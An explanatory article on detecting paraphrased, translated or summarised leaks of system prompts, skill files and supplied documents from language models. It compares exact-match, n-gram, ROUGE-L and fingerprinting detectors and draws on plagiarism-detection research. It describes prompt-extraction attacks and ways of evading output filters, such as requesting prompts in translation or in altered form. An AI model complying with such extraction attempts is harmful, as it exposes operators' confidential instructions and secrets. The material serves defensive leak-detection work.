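# Detecting paraphrased leakage of confidential model instructions and data

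## What counts as a leak when the wording has changed?

A large language model produces an answer by continuing a text, and in most commercial products the user writes only the last part of that text. The *system prompt* comes before the user's message and contains instructions from the operator (the company or person who runs the product) that set the model's role, rules and tone. The operator may also add documents for the model to consult. Users do not see this material, but it is part of the text the model continues, so the model can repeat it. Its answers can also include passages from its training data. Security researchers call it a leak when an answer reveals the main content of text that someone meant to keep private.

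Operators can look for leaks by comparing each answer with the protected text, usually by checking for shared words. This works well on a *verbatim leak*, which repeats the protected wording exactly. A *reworded leak*, which conveys the same content through paraphrase, translation or summary, may share few words with the original. To measure how many reworded leaks a detector misses, evaluators must agree on which answers count as leaks. This is hard because the answers of a model that is working properly also reveal something about its instructions.

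### What people want to keep private

System prompts hold much of what distinguishes products that run on the same model. OpenEvidence, which distributes a medical AI tool, called its system prompt code one of its "crown jewels" in a suit against a competitor, Pathway Medical, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The complaint alleged dozens of attempts to make the tool reveal how it worked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The case ended soon after filing, without a decision on the merits.

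Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps, often also rely on *skill files*. A skill file describes how to do one kind of job, including the steps to follow, the output to produce and the checks to make before finishing. Some come with templates or scripts. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 90,368 published skills by the end of March 2026 and describes a paid marketplace that reports more than $100,000 in earnings for skill creators. Anyone who extracts a skill file can resell it at almost no cost.

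Supplied documents often belong to someone other than the operator. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and publish. Nearly a quarter of the 651,022 custom GPTs in their data had files attached. Of the 566 original files the researchers obtained, 28.8% were copyrighted material, including books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly and internal forms from a listed company. A publisher has more reason than the uploader to protect its textbook, but only the uploader or the platform can check the answers for leaks.

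Training data is the remaining kind of protected text. Authors may object when a model recites their books, and private individuals when it recites their personal details. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats system prompt extraction as a separate problem from this sort of privacy leakage, and the separation makes sense for detection. An operator has the system prompt, which is usually short, so software can compare every answer with all of it. The operator also has the supplied documents, but they can be long. The files that Shen and colleagues measured averaged 117,686 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a leaked paragraph is a tiny fraction of the secret. With training data, the secret could be any passage in a vast collection, and an operator who rents a model from another company normally has no copy to search.

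### From exact copy to inference

In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give real answers that show how gradually a copy turns into something else. They put 44 extraction queries to four models, each working under 212 system prompts, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. One 67-word prompt tells the model to act as a "gnomist" who suggests fun activities and hobbies that people can do anywhere, such as yard design or indoor pastimes for bad weather.

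An exact copy of this prompt scores 1.0. A copy with an added introductory line and one British spelling changed to American scores 0.943. Changing who "you" and "I" refer to lowers the score to about 0.8. A paraphrase that puts the examples before the purpose and drops the word "gnomist" scores 0.5, though it still includes every task in the prompt. One answer that scores 0.298 denies that there is any specific text to repeat, but gives a one-sentence summary of what the system prompt is designed to do.

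Translation is hard to place on this scale because a Chinese version of an English prompt can preserve every instruction while sharing almost no words with the original. Dong and colleagues use such a case to show that a text comparison can classify a complete leak as harmless.

A model may reword its instructions without anyone trying to disguise the leak. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* that custom GPTs tended to paraphrase their instructions when asked for them. A detector that catches only verbatim leaks may therefore miss some leaks obtained by simple requests.

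Inference is at the far end of the scale, where no answer states the protected text but an observer works it out from the model's behaviour. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of security risks, warns that attackers can almost certainly determine many of a prompt's rules just by using the application. *Reduce prompt leak*, an advice page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, contains a small example. The system prompt includes a private formula for a company's earnings and forbids the model to mention it. A user supplies revenue of $100 million, two costs of $40 million and $30 million, and stock compensation of $5 million, and the model correctly answers $35 million. Subtracting the two costs from revenue gives only $30 million, so an attentive user can guess that the formula adds the stock compensation back. Anthropic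 presents this as an example of a prompt that prevents leaks, and the answer does not reveal the formula's wording.

Inference can recover much more than one formula. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs skill files from the visible steps of an agent's work. On average, agents with the reconstructed skills had a success rate 6.88 percentage points higher than agents with no skill file.

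Dong and colleagues define a leak as a case where the model follows the extraction attempt instead of its system prompt and its behaviour reveals the main contents of that prompt. A verbatim copy qualifies, but so does a translated, encoded or rephrased version that reveals the same contents. Nayan and colleagues similarly count verbatim, near-verbatim and semantically equivalent reconstructions, whether they come from one query or several, and Wang and colleagues count a transformed skill file that stays close to the original in meaning. By these definitions, a summary is also a leak if it conveys the main contents, though how much it must include is open to argument. Inferring confidential information from ordinary, correct answers is not a leak, however damaging it may be, because the model has not disclosed anything that a check on its answers could detect.

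### When a refusal looks like a leak

The gnomist series also contains a refusal, which scores 0.410. The model apologises, says that it cannot repeat the content of its system prompt, and offers to keep helping with fun, unique ideas for activities and hobbies that can be done anywhere, perhaps yard design or creative indoor activities. A bot built to suggest hobbies will naturally use words from its instructions when it tells a user what it can help with. Its answer to an ordinary question about rainy afternoons would also reflect the prompt.

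In the same research, human annotators did mark another answer as a leak. The system prompt instructs the model to act as a do-it-yourself expert, and the answer restates the entire prompt in different words, including the guides for beginners and the visual aids. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.374, which is lower than the gnomist refusal's, so any cut-off that flags the paraphrase would also flag the refusal.

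One could argue that the refusal is a leak too, since it reveals the bot's purpose and some of its examples. Dong and colleagues publish no human label for it. The first half of their definition weighs against calling it a leak, because the model declined the request and kept to its task, but a detector that only measures shared words can't take that into account. People also find the boundary difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 500 answers, disagreed on 36, and needed another two hours of discussion to settle them.

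### Counting what a detector gets right

An overlap detector scores each answer and flags those that score above a chosen *threshold*. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is a leak and whether the detector flags it. The table gives the counts of each outcome for ROUGE-L on the 500 hand-labelled answers at two thresholds. The counts follow from the error totals and rates that Dong and colleagues report, which imply 150 leaks and 350 harmless answers.

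| | Threshold 0.46 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks flagged | 119 | 120 |
| Leaks missed | 31 | 30 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless answers passed | 350 | 345 |
| Recall | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Precision | 100% | 96.0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 1.4% |

*Recall* is the share of real leaks that the detector flags, which is 119 out of 150 at the higher threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are leaks, which is 96% because five of the flagged answers are false alarms. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that the detector flags, which is 5 out of 350.

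Lowering the threshold normally increases both recall and false alarms. Here the tradeoff is poor, because the lower threshold catches only one more leak while flagging five harmless answers. The flagged answers would include the gnomist refusal, which scored 0.410, and the lower threshold would still miss the do-it-yourself paraphrase.

Precision also depends on how common leaks are among the answers the detector checks. All 500 answers were replies to extraction attempts, and 30% were leaks. Leaks are presumably much rarer in ordinary traffic, so at the same false positive rate, a far larger share of flags would be false alarms. Rarer leaks alone would not change recall or the false positive rate, but a different kind of answer could change both.

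### Leaks in working applications

Tests on laboratory prompts don't establish whether any of this matters in deployed products. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and four run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category, and sent each one extraction queries already circulating in open-source security communities. In total, 1,064 applications leaked, with rates between 81% and 93.5% depending on the platform.

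The researchers did not have the true system prompts, so they needed another way to tell real leaks from plausible instructions that a model had made up. Where a developer had left contact details, the researchers asked whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise, they repeated the same query ten times and looked for consistent meaning in at least seven of the answers, after which two people reviewed the logs independently and both had to agree. The researchers contacted 368 developers, but they do not report how many of the 1,064 leaks were confirmed by developers rather than inferred from consistency.

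Consistency across repeated attempts is decent evidence of a leak, since a model that invents its instructions will often invent different ones each time. It is weaker evidence for a reworded leak than for a verbatim one. Ten identical paragraphs are hard to explain unless the model is copying something, but a model might produce ten loose descriptions of a travel planner just from the application's public name and blurb.

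Wei and colleagues faced the same difficulty with 10,000 custom GPTs, and they report that 98.8% disclosed their instructions. They checked for a standard opening sentence that OpenAI places in every GPT's instructions, and they compared repeated extractions from a sample. For 50 of the hardest cases, they also built a copy from the extracted instructions and asked the copy and the original the same questions. The opening sentence is a strong sign that extracted instructions are authentic, but a paraphrase that dropped it would have failed the check, so their figure mostly concerns leaks close to the original wording.

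Every prompt that leaked in the survey by Yang and colleagues exposed the application's tasks and rules in enough detail for someone to rebuild it. Much smaller shares of cases exposed details of workflows and tools (5.1%), material from private documents (4.7%), developers' personal information, such as home addresses (2.9%), access secrets (1.6%), or a platform's internal rules for resisting attacks (0.8%). One popular travel-planning application had the key to a paid mapping service in its system prompt, and the developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to disclose the prompt, so such instructions often fail. Judging whether they help at all would require knowing how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had them.

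OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret. It says they should store keys and passwords elsewhere and not depend on the model for access control, and that disclosure of the prompt is then not the real risk. For the 1.6% of prompts with access secrets, this is surely the right remedy, and a better one than any detector. It does less to protect the working logic that all the leaked prompts exposed. Anthropic advises operators to leave out proprietary details that the model does not need, but the model needs its tasks and rules. An operator who considers those valuable has to keep them in the prompt and check the model's answers for leaks.

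## How do overlap detectors work, and which changes defeat them?

Suppose a shop's customer-service bot has this rule in its system prompt: "Never offer a refund above 50 dollars without approval from a manager." The rule is 12 words long, and an answer could give it away in several ways without repeating it exactly:

- **Light edit:** "Never offer a refund greater than 50 dollars without prior approval from a manager."
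- **Paraphrase:** "A manager must approve any refund of more than 50 dollars."
- **French translation:** "Ne proposez jamais de remboursement supérieur à 50 dollars sans l'accord d'un responsable."
- **Summary:** "Refunds over 50 dollars need approval."

The bot might also tell a customer, "I can offer you a refund of 20 dollars on this order today." That answer is harmless but, like the hobby bot's refusal, it shares some words with the instructions. A detector should flag the four reworded leaks and pass this offer. None of the overlap detectors described below can do both, though they fail on different examples.

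### Searching for an exact string

The fastest check looks for the whole protected text inside the answer. It takes time roughly proportional to the length of the two texts, and a single changed character defeats it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) used a slightly less strict version to grade extraction attempts. It looked for each sentence of the prompt separately, so an opening such as "Sure, here are" or a numbered list would not prevent a match.

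Even this version misses copies that differ only in capital letters or spaces. On a set of 153 role-playing prompts, it counted 14.4% as extracted from Llama-2-chat-7B, while a looser test that required 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order counted 76.5%. Small changes of wording may explain some of that gap, but a check that misses most near-complete copies is too brittle to use alone.

Normalising both texts before comparing them removes many of these trivial differences. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the usual first pass in copy detection, which deletes spaces and punctuation and converts capitals to lower case. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, needs its own step because it can encode the same visible text in different ways. An accented é may be one character or an e followed by an accent, and Latin letters also have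 full-width forms for use with East Asian scripts. Unicode's compatibility normalisation makes these variants identical. It does not remove every invisible character or replace Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so a careful filter handles those separately.

All of this takes a quick pass through each text, but it doesn't help detect the light edit, which uses different words. It also affects how to read published results, because "substring match" can refer to two different tests. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) require an exact substring in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, while earlier work ignored punctuation.

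An operator can also plant something to search for. A *canary string* is a random code that the operator adds to the system prompt and that has no other reason to appear in an answer. Searching for it is cheap however long the prompt is, and a match is almost never a false alarm. PyPI's *system prompt leak scan*, a small Python package, offers a similar check for phrases unique to the prompt. It ignores case and treats two matching phrases as more serious than one. (Researchers also plant canaries in training data, to test what a model memorises.)

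A canary check misses a leak when the answer reveals the instructions but leaves out the canary. A paraphrase or summary of the refund rule would probably leave it out, while a translation of the whole prompt might keep it because the canary is a code with nothing to translate.

Exact search works better when the string is the secret. *Tensor Trust* (2023) uses data from an online game where players try to make a model reveal a short access code, and its benchmark checks whether the code appears in the output, ignoring case. To find extraction attempts in the game's records, the researchers also looked for players who entered the correct code immediately after an attack. This can reveal a leak even when the code is disguised in the output, but few operators have such clear evidence of what a user learned.

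### Looking for shared runs of words

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest n-gram filter blocks any answer that shares an n-gram with the secret. The software lists the secret's n-grams once, then checks each of the answer's n-grams against that list. The time to check an answer therefore grows with the answer's length but hardly at all with the secret's.

The refund rule contains eight 5-grams. Replacing "above" with "greater than" breaks the five that include "above". Adding "prior" between "without" and "approval" breaks the four that contain both words. One 5-gram is in both groups, so the two changes together break all eight, and the light edit passes the filter. A 4-gram filter would catch it, because "never offer a refund" and "approval from a manager" are still intact. But a shop's bot could easily use "approval from a manager" in an ordinary answer about something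 else, and the 4-gram filter would flag that answer too.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the output shared a 5-gram with the prompt. It reduced extraction to 0% on three models, including GPT-4, when they requested a verbatim copy. They then asked other models for the prompt in an altered form that the researchers could convert back. This recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the dataset, but extraction stayed at or near zero with Alpaca-7B, a small model that was worse at following the instructions. Models have become far more capable since then, so the filter would presumably do worse against the same approach today.

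Translation also gets around this kind of filter. Zhang and colleagues obtained Bing Chat's system prompt in Japanese, while the same request in English failed. They think this was probably because Microsoft's service checked its output for verbatim copies.

Das and colleagues used a filter that searches for the whole prompt and also blocks any shared run of words longer than a set length. On one collection of short prompts, the filter reduced an attack's success rate against Llama-3 from 99.04% to 0.16%. On another, a different attack still succeeded 32.28% of the time.

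Even the lower figure needs some care, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer and the prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, which compares numerical representations of their meaning. They note that extra text around an extracted prompt lowers this score. Some answers that passed the filter and counted as failed attacks may therefore have been padded or partial leaks.

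### Measuring the share of matching runs

A detector can measure how much of the two texts matches, rather than reacting to a single match. Broder did this for web pages in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), calling runs of consecutive words *shingles*. *Resemblance*, now better known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct shingles that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. *Containment* divides the number of shared shingles by the total number of distinct shingles in one of the texts, which for leak detection should be the secret.

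The refund rule has 11 two-word shingles and the light edit has 13, and they share eight. Their Jaccard similarity is 8 / (11 + 13 − 8), or 0.50, and the containment of the rule in the edit is 8/11, or 0.73. With three-word shingles, Jaccard similarity drops to 5/17, or 0.29, because, as Broder warns, changing one word alters as many shingles as each shingle has words. Very short shingles have the opposite problem, because they record little about word order.

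Containment is better than Jaccard similarity for detecting leaks because the secret may be a small part of a long answer. If a 100-word answer includes the refund rule verbatim, containment is 1, but Jaccard similarity with two-word shingles is only about 0.11.

Storing and comparing every shingle takes a lot of space and computation when the protected text is a large collection of documents. *Document fingerprinting* reduces both by converting each shingle into a number, called a hash, and keeping only some of the hashes. Broder's fixed-size samples take up 300 to 800 bytes per document and are enough to estimate the resemblance of two documents. Estimating containment requires a sample that grows with the document. Schleimer and colleagues point out that a fixed-size sample of a book would probably have nothing in common with the sample for a paragraph taken from it.

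*Winnowing* finds partial copies. After normalising the text, the software hashes every run of k characters. A *rolling hash* makes this fast by updating the previous value instead of starting again each time. The software then slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost, if there is a tie). Neighbouring windows often have the same smallest hash, so on random data the method keeps only about 2 / (w + 1) of the hashes.

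Because every window contributes a fingerprint, winnowing always detects a shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters. It ignores matches shorter than k characters, except in rare cases where different runs have the same hash. In a test on 500,000 web pages, with k set to 50 and w to 100, Schleimer and colleagues kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or about 2%.

Those settings guarantee detection only for matches of at least 149 characters, and the refund rule has just 58 without spaces. Smaller settings would help detect the light edit, whose longest unbroken match is "approvalfromamanager", at 20 characters. For the paraphrase and the translation, the longest match is "50dollars", at nine. A detector set to catch that would also flag any answer that mentioned a price of 50 dollars. There is little reason to sample n-grams for a single system prompt, because the full list is small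 enough to keep.

### Allowing gaps with ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L, which researchers originally used to evaluate summaries, allows other words to come between the matching ones. If the longest sequence that the two texts share has L words, the secret has m and the answer has n, then:

- ROUGE-L recall = L / m
- ROUGE-L precision = L / n
- ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (m + n), which is the harmonic mean of the other two

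ROUGE-L recall, the share of one secret's words that the answer reproduces in order, is different from a detector's recall.

The standard way to find L is to fill in a grid with one cell for each pair of words, so the number of cells grows with m times n. A 1,000-word prompt and a 500-word answer need 500,000 cells, which a computer can fill almost instantly. Comparing the same answer with a 100,000-word document takes 50 million cells, and an operator with thousands of such documents would first have to narrow down which ones to compare.

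The table applies these scores to the refund example, ignoring case and punctuation at the end of a sentence and splitting words at spaces.

| Answer | Words | Shared 5-grams | Jaccard, two-word shingles | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 12 | 8 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 24/24 = 1.00 |
| Light edit | 14 | 0 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 22/26 = 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 11 | 0 | 2/19 = 0.11 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 8/23 = 0.35 |
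| French translation | 13 | 0 | 1/22 = 0.05 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| Summary | 6 | 0 | 1/15 = 0.07 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| Harmless offer | 13 | 0 | 1/22 = 0.05 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 8/25 = 0.32 |

ROUGE-L handles the light edit well because the edit is missing only one word of the original, "above". The paraphrase scores low partly because it moves "manager" to the front. Its longest match is "a … refund … 50 dollars", and "manager" can't be part of it because that word comes last in the rule. The harmless offer matches "offer … a refund … dollars" and gets the same recall, so no recall threshold can separate it from the paraphrase.

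A detector that ignores word order can still miss the paraphrase. The Python package on PyPI includes a check that triggers when 60% of the prompt's tokens appear in an answer and, according to its documentation, works even on rephrased text. But the paraphrase contains at most half of the rule's words, even if its single "a" is counted as a match for both in the original.

More normalisation helps only slightly. Reducing words to their stems would match "refunds" with "refund" and raise the summary's recall to 4/12, but would not change the paraphrase's recall. Removing accents would raise the translation's recall to 3/12, but only through a coincidental match between the French "à" and the English "a". A high score also does not establish that an answer conveys the right content. If "Always" replaced "Never" at the start of the rule, ROUGE-L recall would be 11/12, the same as for the light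 edit.

### Why thresholds are hard to set

Extra text lowers ROUGE-L F1 but not recall. If an n-word answer includes the whole of an m-word secret, recall is 1 no matter what else the answer includes, but F1 is 2m / (m + n). In a 100-word answer, a verbatim copy of the refund rule has an F1 of only 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter based on F1 lets a complete copy through once the answer is three times as long as the secret. An ordinary reply could easily be that long without anyone trying to hide the leak.

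*LeakDojo* (2026) is a framework for testing leaks from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents to help a model answer. It grades attacks by counting a fetched passage as leaked if ROUGE-L recall is above 0.5. The researchers chose recall because F1 would give too low a score to long answers that still contained sensitive text. But the framework's output filter blocks an answer only when its ROUGE-L F1 is above 0.5, so an answer can pass the filter and still count as a leak. If the filter compares an answer with one passage at a time, an answer that copies five equally long passages in full has an F1 of 0.33 against each.

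Recall has the opposite weakness, since a longer answer has more chances to include common words in the right order. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security evaluation of the models behind AI agents, corrects for this by subtracting 0.1 from ROUGE-L recall, treating anything negative as zero, and dividing by 0.9. This brings the scores of unrelated texts closer to zero. The correction can't separate the refund paraphrase from the harmless offer, both of which drop from 0.33 to 0.26, and it subtracts the same 0.1 whether the answer has ten words or a thousand.

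Results from Nayan and colleagues also show background overlap. They ran PLeak, which automatically searches for extraction queries, against a model defended by AdvGuard. Across seven datasets, exact and substring match rates were between 0 and 0.02, but ROUGE-L was between 0.11 and 0.27. Most of the ROUGE-L overlap is probably chance, though an average score can't rule out a few reworded leaks.

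Whole-text scores also treat all words as equally important. Suppose the refund rule is a 12-word line in a 600-word system prompt. An answer that copies only that line has a recall of about 0.02, plus whatever the rest of the answer matches by chance. An answer that copies everything except that line scores at least 0.98, even if the refund limit was the only thing the operator cared about. A 5-gram filter would catch the copied line. Scoring each sentence of the prompt separately would also catch it, but short sentences are easier to match by chance, as the harmless offer's score of 0.33 shows.

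Partial copies can also occur when an answer reaches its length limit. To allow for this, the *sysprompt extraction* detector in garak, an open-source tool for testing models, gives a score of 0.95 if the whole output is a verbatim excerpt from the system prompt. Otherwise, it scores the output by n-gram overlap, with n set to 4 by default. The 0.95 score wouldn't apply to the copied refund line if the bot added a sentence of its own.

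### Thresholds for grading and for blocking

Published thresholds vary widely, partly because people chose them for different purposes. Researchers who grade attacks want to be confident that each success they count is real, while operators who block outputs have to weigh missed leaks against interruptions to ordinary answers.

| Source | What it measures | Threshold | Purpose | Flags the light edit? |
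|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ROUGE-L recall | 0.9 or more | Grading attacks | Yes (0.92) |
| *Raccoon* | ROUGE-L recall | Above 0.8 | Grading attacks | Yes (0.92) |
| *LeakDojo* | ROUGE-L recall | Above 0.5 | Grading attacks | Yes (0.92) |
| *LeakDojo* | ROUGE-L F1 | Above 0.5 | Blocking outputs | Yes (0.85) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shared 5-grams | One or more | Blocking outputs | No (0) |
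| PyPI | Share of the prompt's tokens | 60% by default | Flagging outputs | Yes (92%) |
| Guardrails AI | Fuzzy string similarity | Above 40 out of 100 by default | Flagging outputs | Depends on the formula |

The 0.8 threshold comes from *Raccoon*, a prompt extraction benchmark (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It suits comparisons of attacks and models, but an output filter with the same threshold would release an answer containing three quarters of a system prompt word for word. The paraphrase, translation and summary of the refund rule score below every threshold in the table for which the score is known.

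The threshold matters less when models either copy a passage completely or refuse. In one *LeakDojo* test on medical documents, raising the recall threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 only lowered an attack's success rate from 60.6% to 60.5%. For a different attack on a collection of company emails, the same change lowered the rate from 24.8% to 12.0%. When many outputs are partial copies, the choice of threshold can greatly change the leak rate an evaluator reports for the same outputs.

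The last row of the table is Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026), part of a public library of safety checks for language models. It compares an answer with the system prompt using rapidfuzz, a package for approximate string matching. Rapidfuzz offers several formulas that respond differently to extra text, and the documentation does not specify which one the check uses. The check's default threshold of 40 is therefore not equivalent to a ROUGE-L score of 0.4. By default, the check also takes no action when an answer fails, so an operator who wants to block leaks has to change that setting.

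In the documentation's example, the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The check passes "Here is some safe output" and flags "I am a helpful assistant." The flagged sentence is indeed similar to the prompt, but many chatbots would describe themselves this way whatever their instructions were. An operator would need to test the threshold on the product's own harmless answers before using it to block anything.

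## What did plagiarism research find about disguised copying?

Plagiarism researchers measured how rewording affects overlap detectors long before leaked system prompts became a concern. They call any change that disguises copied text *obfuscation*, whether a person or a program makes it. Their test collections are also much larger. One from 2010 has about 42,000 disguised passages, while Dong and colleagues had 150 hand-labelled leaks.

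### The PAN competitions

Most of this evidence comes from PAN, a workshop series that held yearly plagiarism detection competitions from 2009 to 2015. The organisers copied passages from some documents into others, disguised many of them, and invited teams to submit software to find them. In the early years, the software had to search a large collection for likely sources and then find the copied passages. *Overview of the 5th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2013) explains that the organisers tested these two steps separately from 2012. The second step is *text alignment*, which PAN's *Text Alignment 2013* (2013) defines as finding every reused passage, at its full length, in a given pair of documents. Text alignment is the better model for leak detection, because an operator already has the protected text.

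In the organisers' 2010 collection, 40% of the copied passages were exact. Programs altered most of the others by shuffling, adding, deleting or replacing words and short phrases. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rewrote about 6%. The 2013 text-alignment collection has 10,000 pairs of documents in five equal groups: unaltered copies, random edits, back-translations, summaries written by people, and pairs with no reused text.

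Random editing does not produce a real paraphrase. It might turn the refund rule into "Never a refund offer above dollars 50 approval without from manager a", which keeps all 12 words but no more than two in a row from the original. *Back-translation* means translating a passage into another language, sometimes through several, and then back into the original. The result is usually a readable paraphrase. The original and the paraphrase are both in English, so a good score on back-translation does not show that a detector would recognise a French version of an English prompt.

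Participants also built their own collections for the 2015 competition. Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues (2015) examined five of these collections and judged that most of the passages were heavily reworded but kept their original meaning, which random edits often destroy.

### The plagdet score

PAN ranked text-alignment systems by a score called *plagdet*. Kraus (2016), in *Plagiarism Detection*, gives the formula:

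plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

F1 combines precision and recall as it does in ROUGE-L, but PAN calculates both from characters. Recall is the average share of each reused passage that the software marked. Precision is the average share of each marked stretch that is reused text. Granularity is the average number of marked stretches per passage, counting only passages that the software found. If each of those passages has one marked stretch, granularity is 1, the logarithm is also 1, and plagdet equals F1.

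*Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing* (Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three reused passages, in which the detection software flags five stretches of text. Three of these fall on the first passage and cover five of its seven characters. Another covers all three characters of the second passage, plus four characters of ordinary text. The last is a false alarm, and the software misses the third passage.

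- Recall = (5/7 + 3/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.571
- Precision = (2/4 + 1/1 + 2/2 + 0 + 3/7) / 5 = 0.586
- F1 = 0.578
- Granularity = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2
- Plagdet = 0.578 / log₂(3) = 0.365

The penalty for split detections makes sense when a teacher has to read the report, but it is irrelevant to an output filter, which needs only one detection to stop an answer. PAN recall also differs from the share of leaks that a detector flags. A PAN recall of 0.5 could mean that the software found half of every passage. A leak filter built on it would then miss nothing. The same score could also mean that the software found half the passages and none of the rest.

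The best plagdet score rose from 0.56 in 2011 to 0.878 in 2014, according to Kraus. Some of the increase was real progress, but the test collections also changed, and the task became easier when entrants no longer had to find the sources.

### Recall by type of disguise

*A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications* (Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues, 2021) describes a matcher that works much like the n-gram filters for system prompts. The researchers built it to compile Webis-STEREO-21, a list of 91 million reused passages in 4.2 million research papers. It looks for runs of eight words that appear in both documents and joins matches within 250 characters of each other. On the PAN 2013 collection, it had a recall of 0.90 on plain copies, 0.11 on random edits, 0.16 on back-translations and 0.10 on summaries.

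Those low figures partly reflect the researchers' choice to favour precision. They tried different run lengths and joining distances, and compared them using precision, recall and F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Their final settings have a precision of 0.93 and an overall recall of 0.46, giving an F0.5 of 0.77 but an F1 of only 0.62. This was reasonable for their purpose. False matches would spoil the dataset, since nobody can check 91 million matches by hand, and they expected most reuse in science to be fairly literal. An operator who copied these settings would miss even the light edit of the refund rule, because its longest unbroken runs are four words.

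The overall recall of 0.46 is also misleadingly high. It is close to the average of all five groups of document pairs, including the group with no reused text, which counts as 1.00 because there was nothing to miss. The average of the other four is 0.32.

Competition entries did much better on the same disguises. *GNAT* (Pial and Skiena, 2023) lists results for the three best teams of 2013: Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos (*Text Alignment Module in CoReMo 2.1 Plagiarism Detector*, 2013), Kong's team, and Suchomel's team. It also includes the 2014 winner, from Sanchez-Perez's team, and two versions of Pial and Skiena's own alignment tool. One version compares sentences or paragraphs by the words they share, and the other by their embeddings.

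| System | Recall: plain copies | Recall: random edits | Recall: back-translation | Recall: summaries | Precision, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gienapp and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Kong's team, 2013 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Suchomel's team, 2013 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
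| Sanchez-Perez's team, 2014 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| GNAT, shared words | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GNAT, embeddings | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The 2014 winner found 89% of the back-translated text, against 16% for the eight-word matcher, and its precision was only five points lower. So back-translation leaves plenty of evidence, but a detector that requires long exact runs misses most of it. Software can use that evidence without representing meaning. Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos still matched n-grams, but they reached 0.81 by letting the n-grams skip words and using the surrounding context.

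Summaries are harder to detect. Among the competition entries in the table, Suchomel's team had the highest recall, 0.56, but its precision on summaries was only 0.67. The shared-words version of GNAT had a recall of 0.68 but a precision of only 0.39. The embedding version had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.93, by far the best result for summaries. This is one of the few cases where comparing meaning clearly works better than comparing words.

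The order is reversed on random edits, where the shared-words version beats the embedding version by 0.74 to 0.43, probably because scrambled sentences keep their vocabulary but have no clear meaning for an embedding to represent. Language models write fluent paraphrases, so the results for back-translation and summaries are a better guide to reworded leaks.

There is also reason to discount the competition scores, since Gienapp and colleagues rate both winning systems in the table as highly specific to PAN's data. Kraus describes a later winner that used the length of a suspicious passage to judge whether it was a summary, and changed its settings accordingly. This helps when the organisers use the same few disguises throughout the collection. An operator doesn't know in advance which disguises to expect, and someone who extracts a prompt can mix several kinds of rewording in one answer.

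### Which paraphrases are hardest to detect

Human rewriting was a small part of the 2010 collection, but it was by far the hardest kind of copying to detect. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues compared the results of 17 systems. The best recall was 0.71 on the whole collection, 0.27 on the passages that people had rewritten, and 0.13 on the 847 rewritten passages of 50 words or fewer.

A different system had the best recall each time. The recall of the competition's winning system, by Kasprzak and Brandejs, fell from 0.69 on the whole collection to 0.18 on human rewriting and 0.02 on the short passages. It sorted the words in each run of five, then looked for matching runs. The system with the best recall on the short passages, by Costa-jussà's team, compared single words after reducing them to their stems and removing very common ones. This made it more tolerant of rewording but much less precise,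 with a precision of 0.18 on the whole collection against the winner's 0.94.

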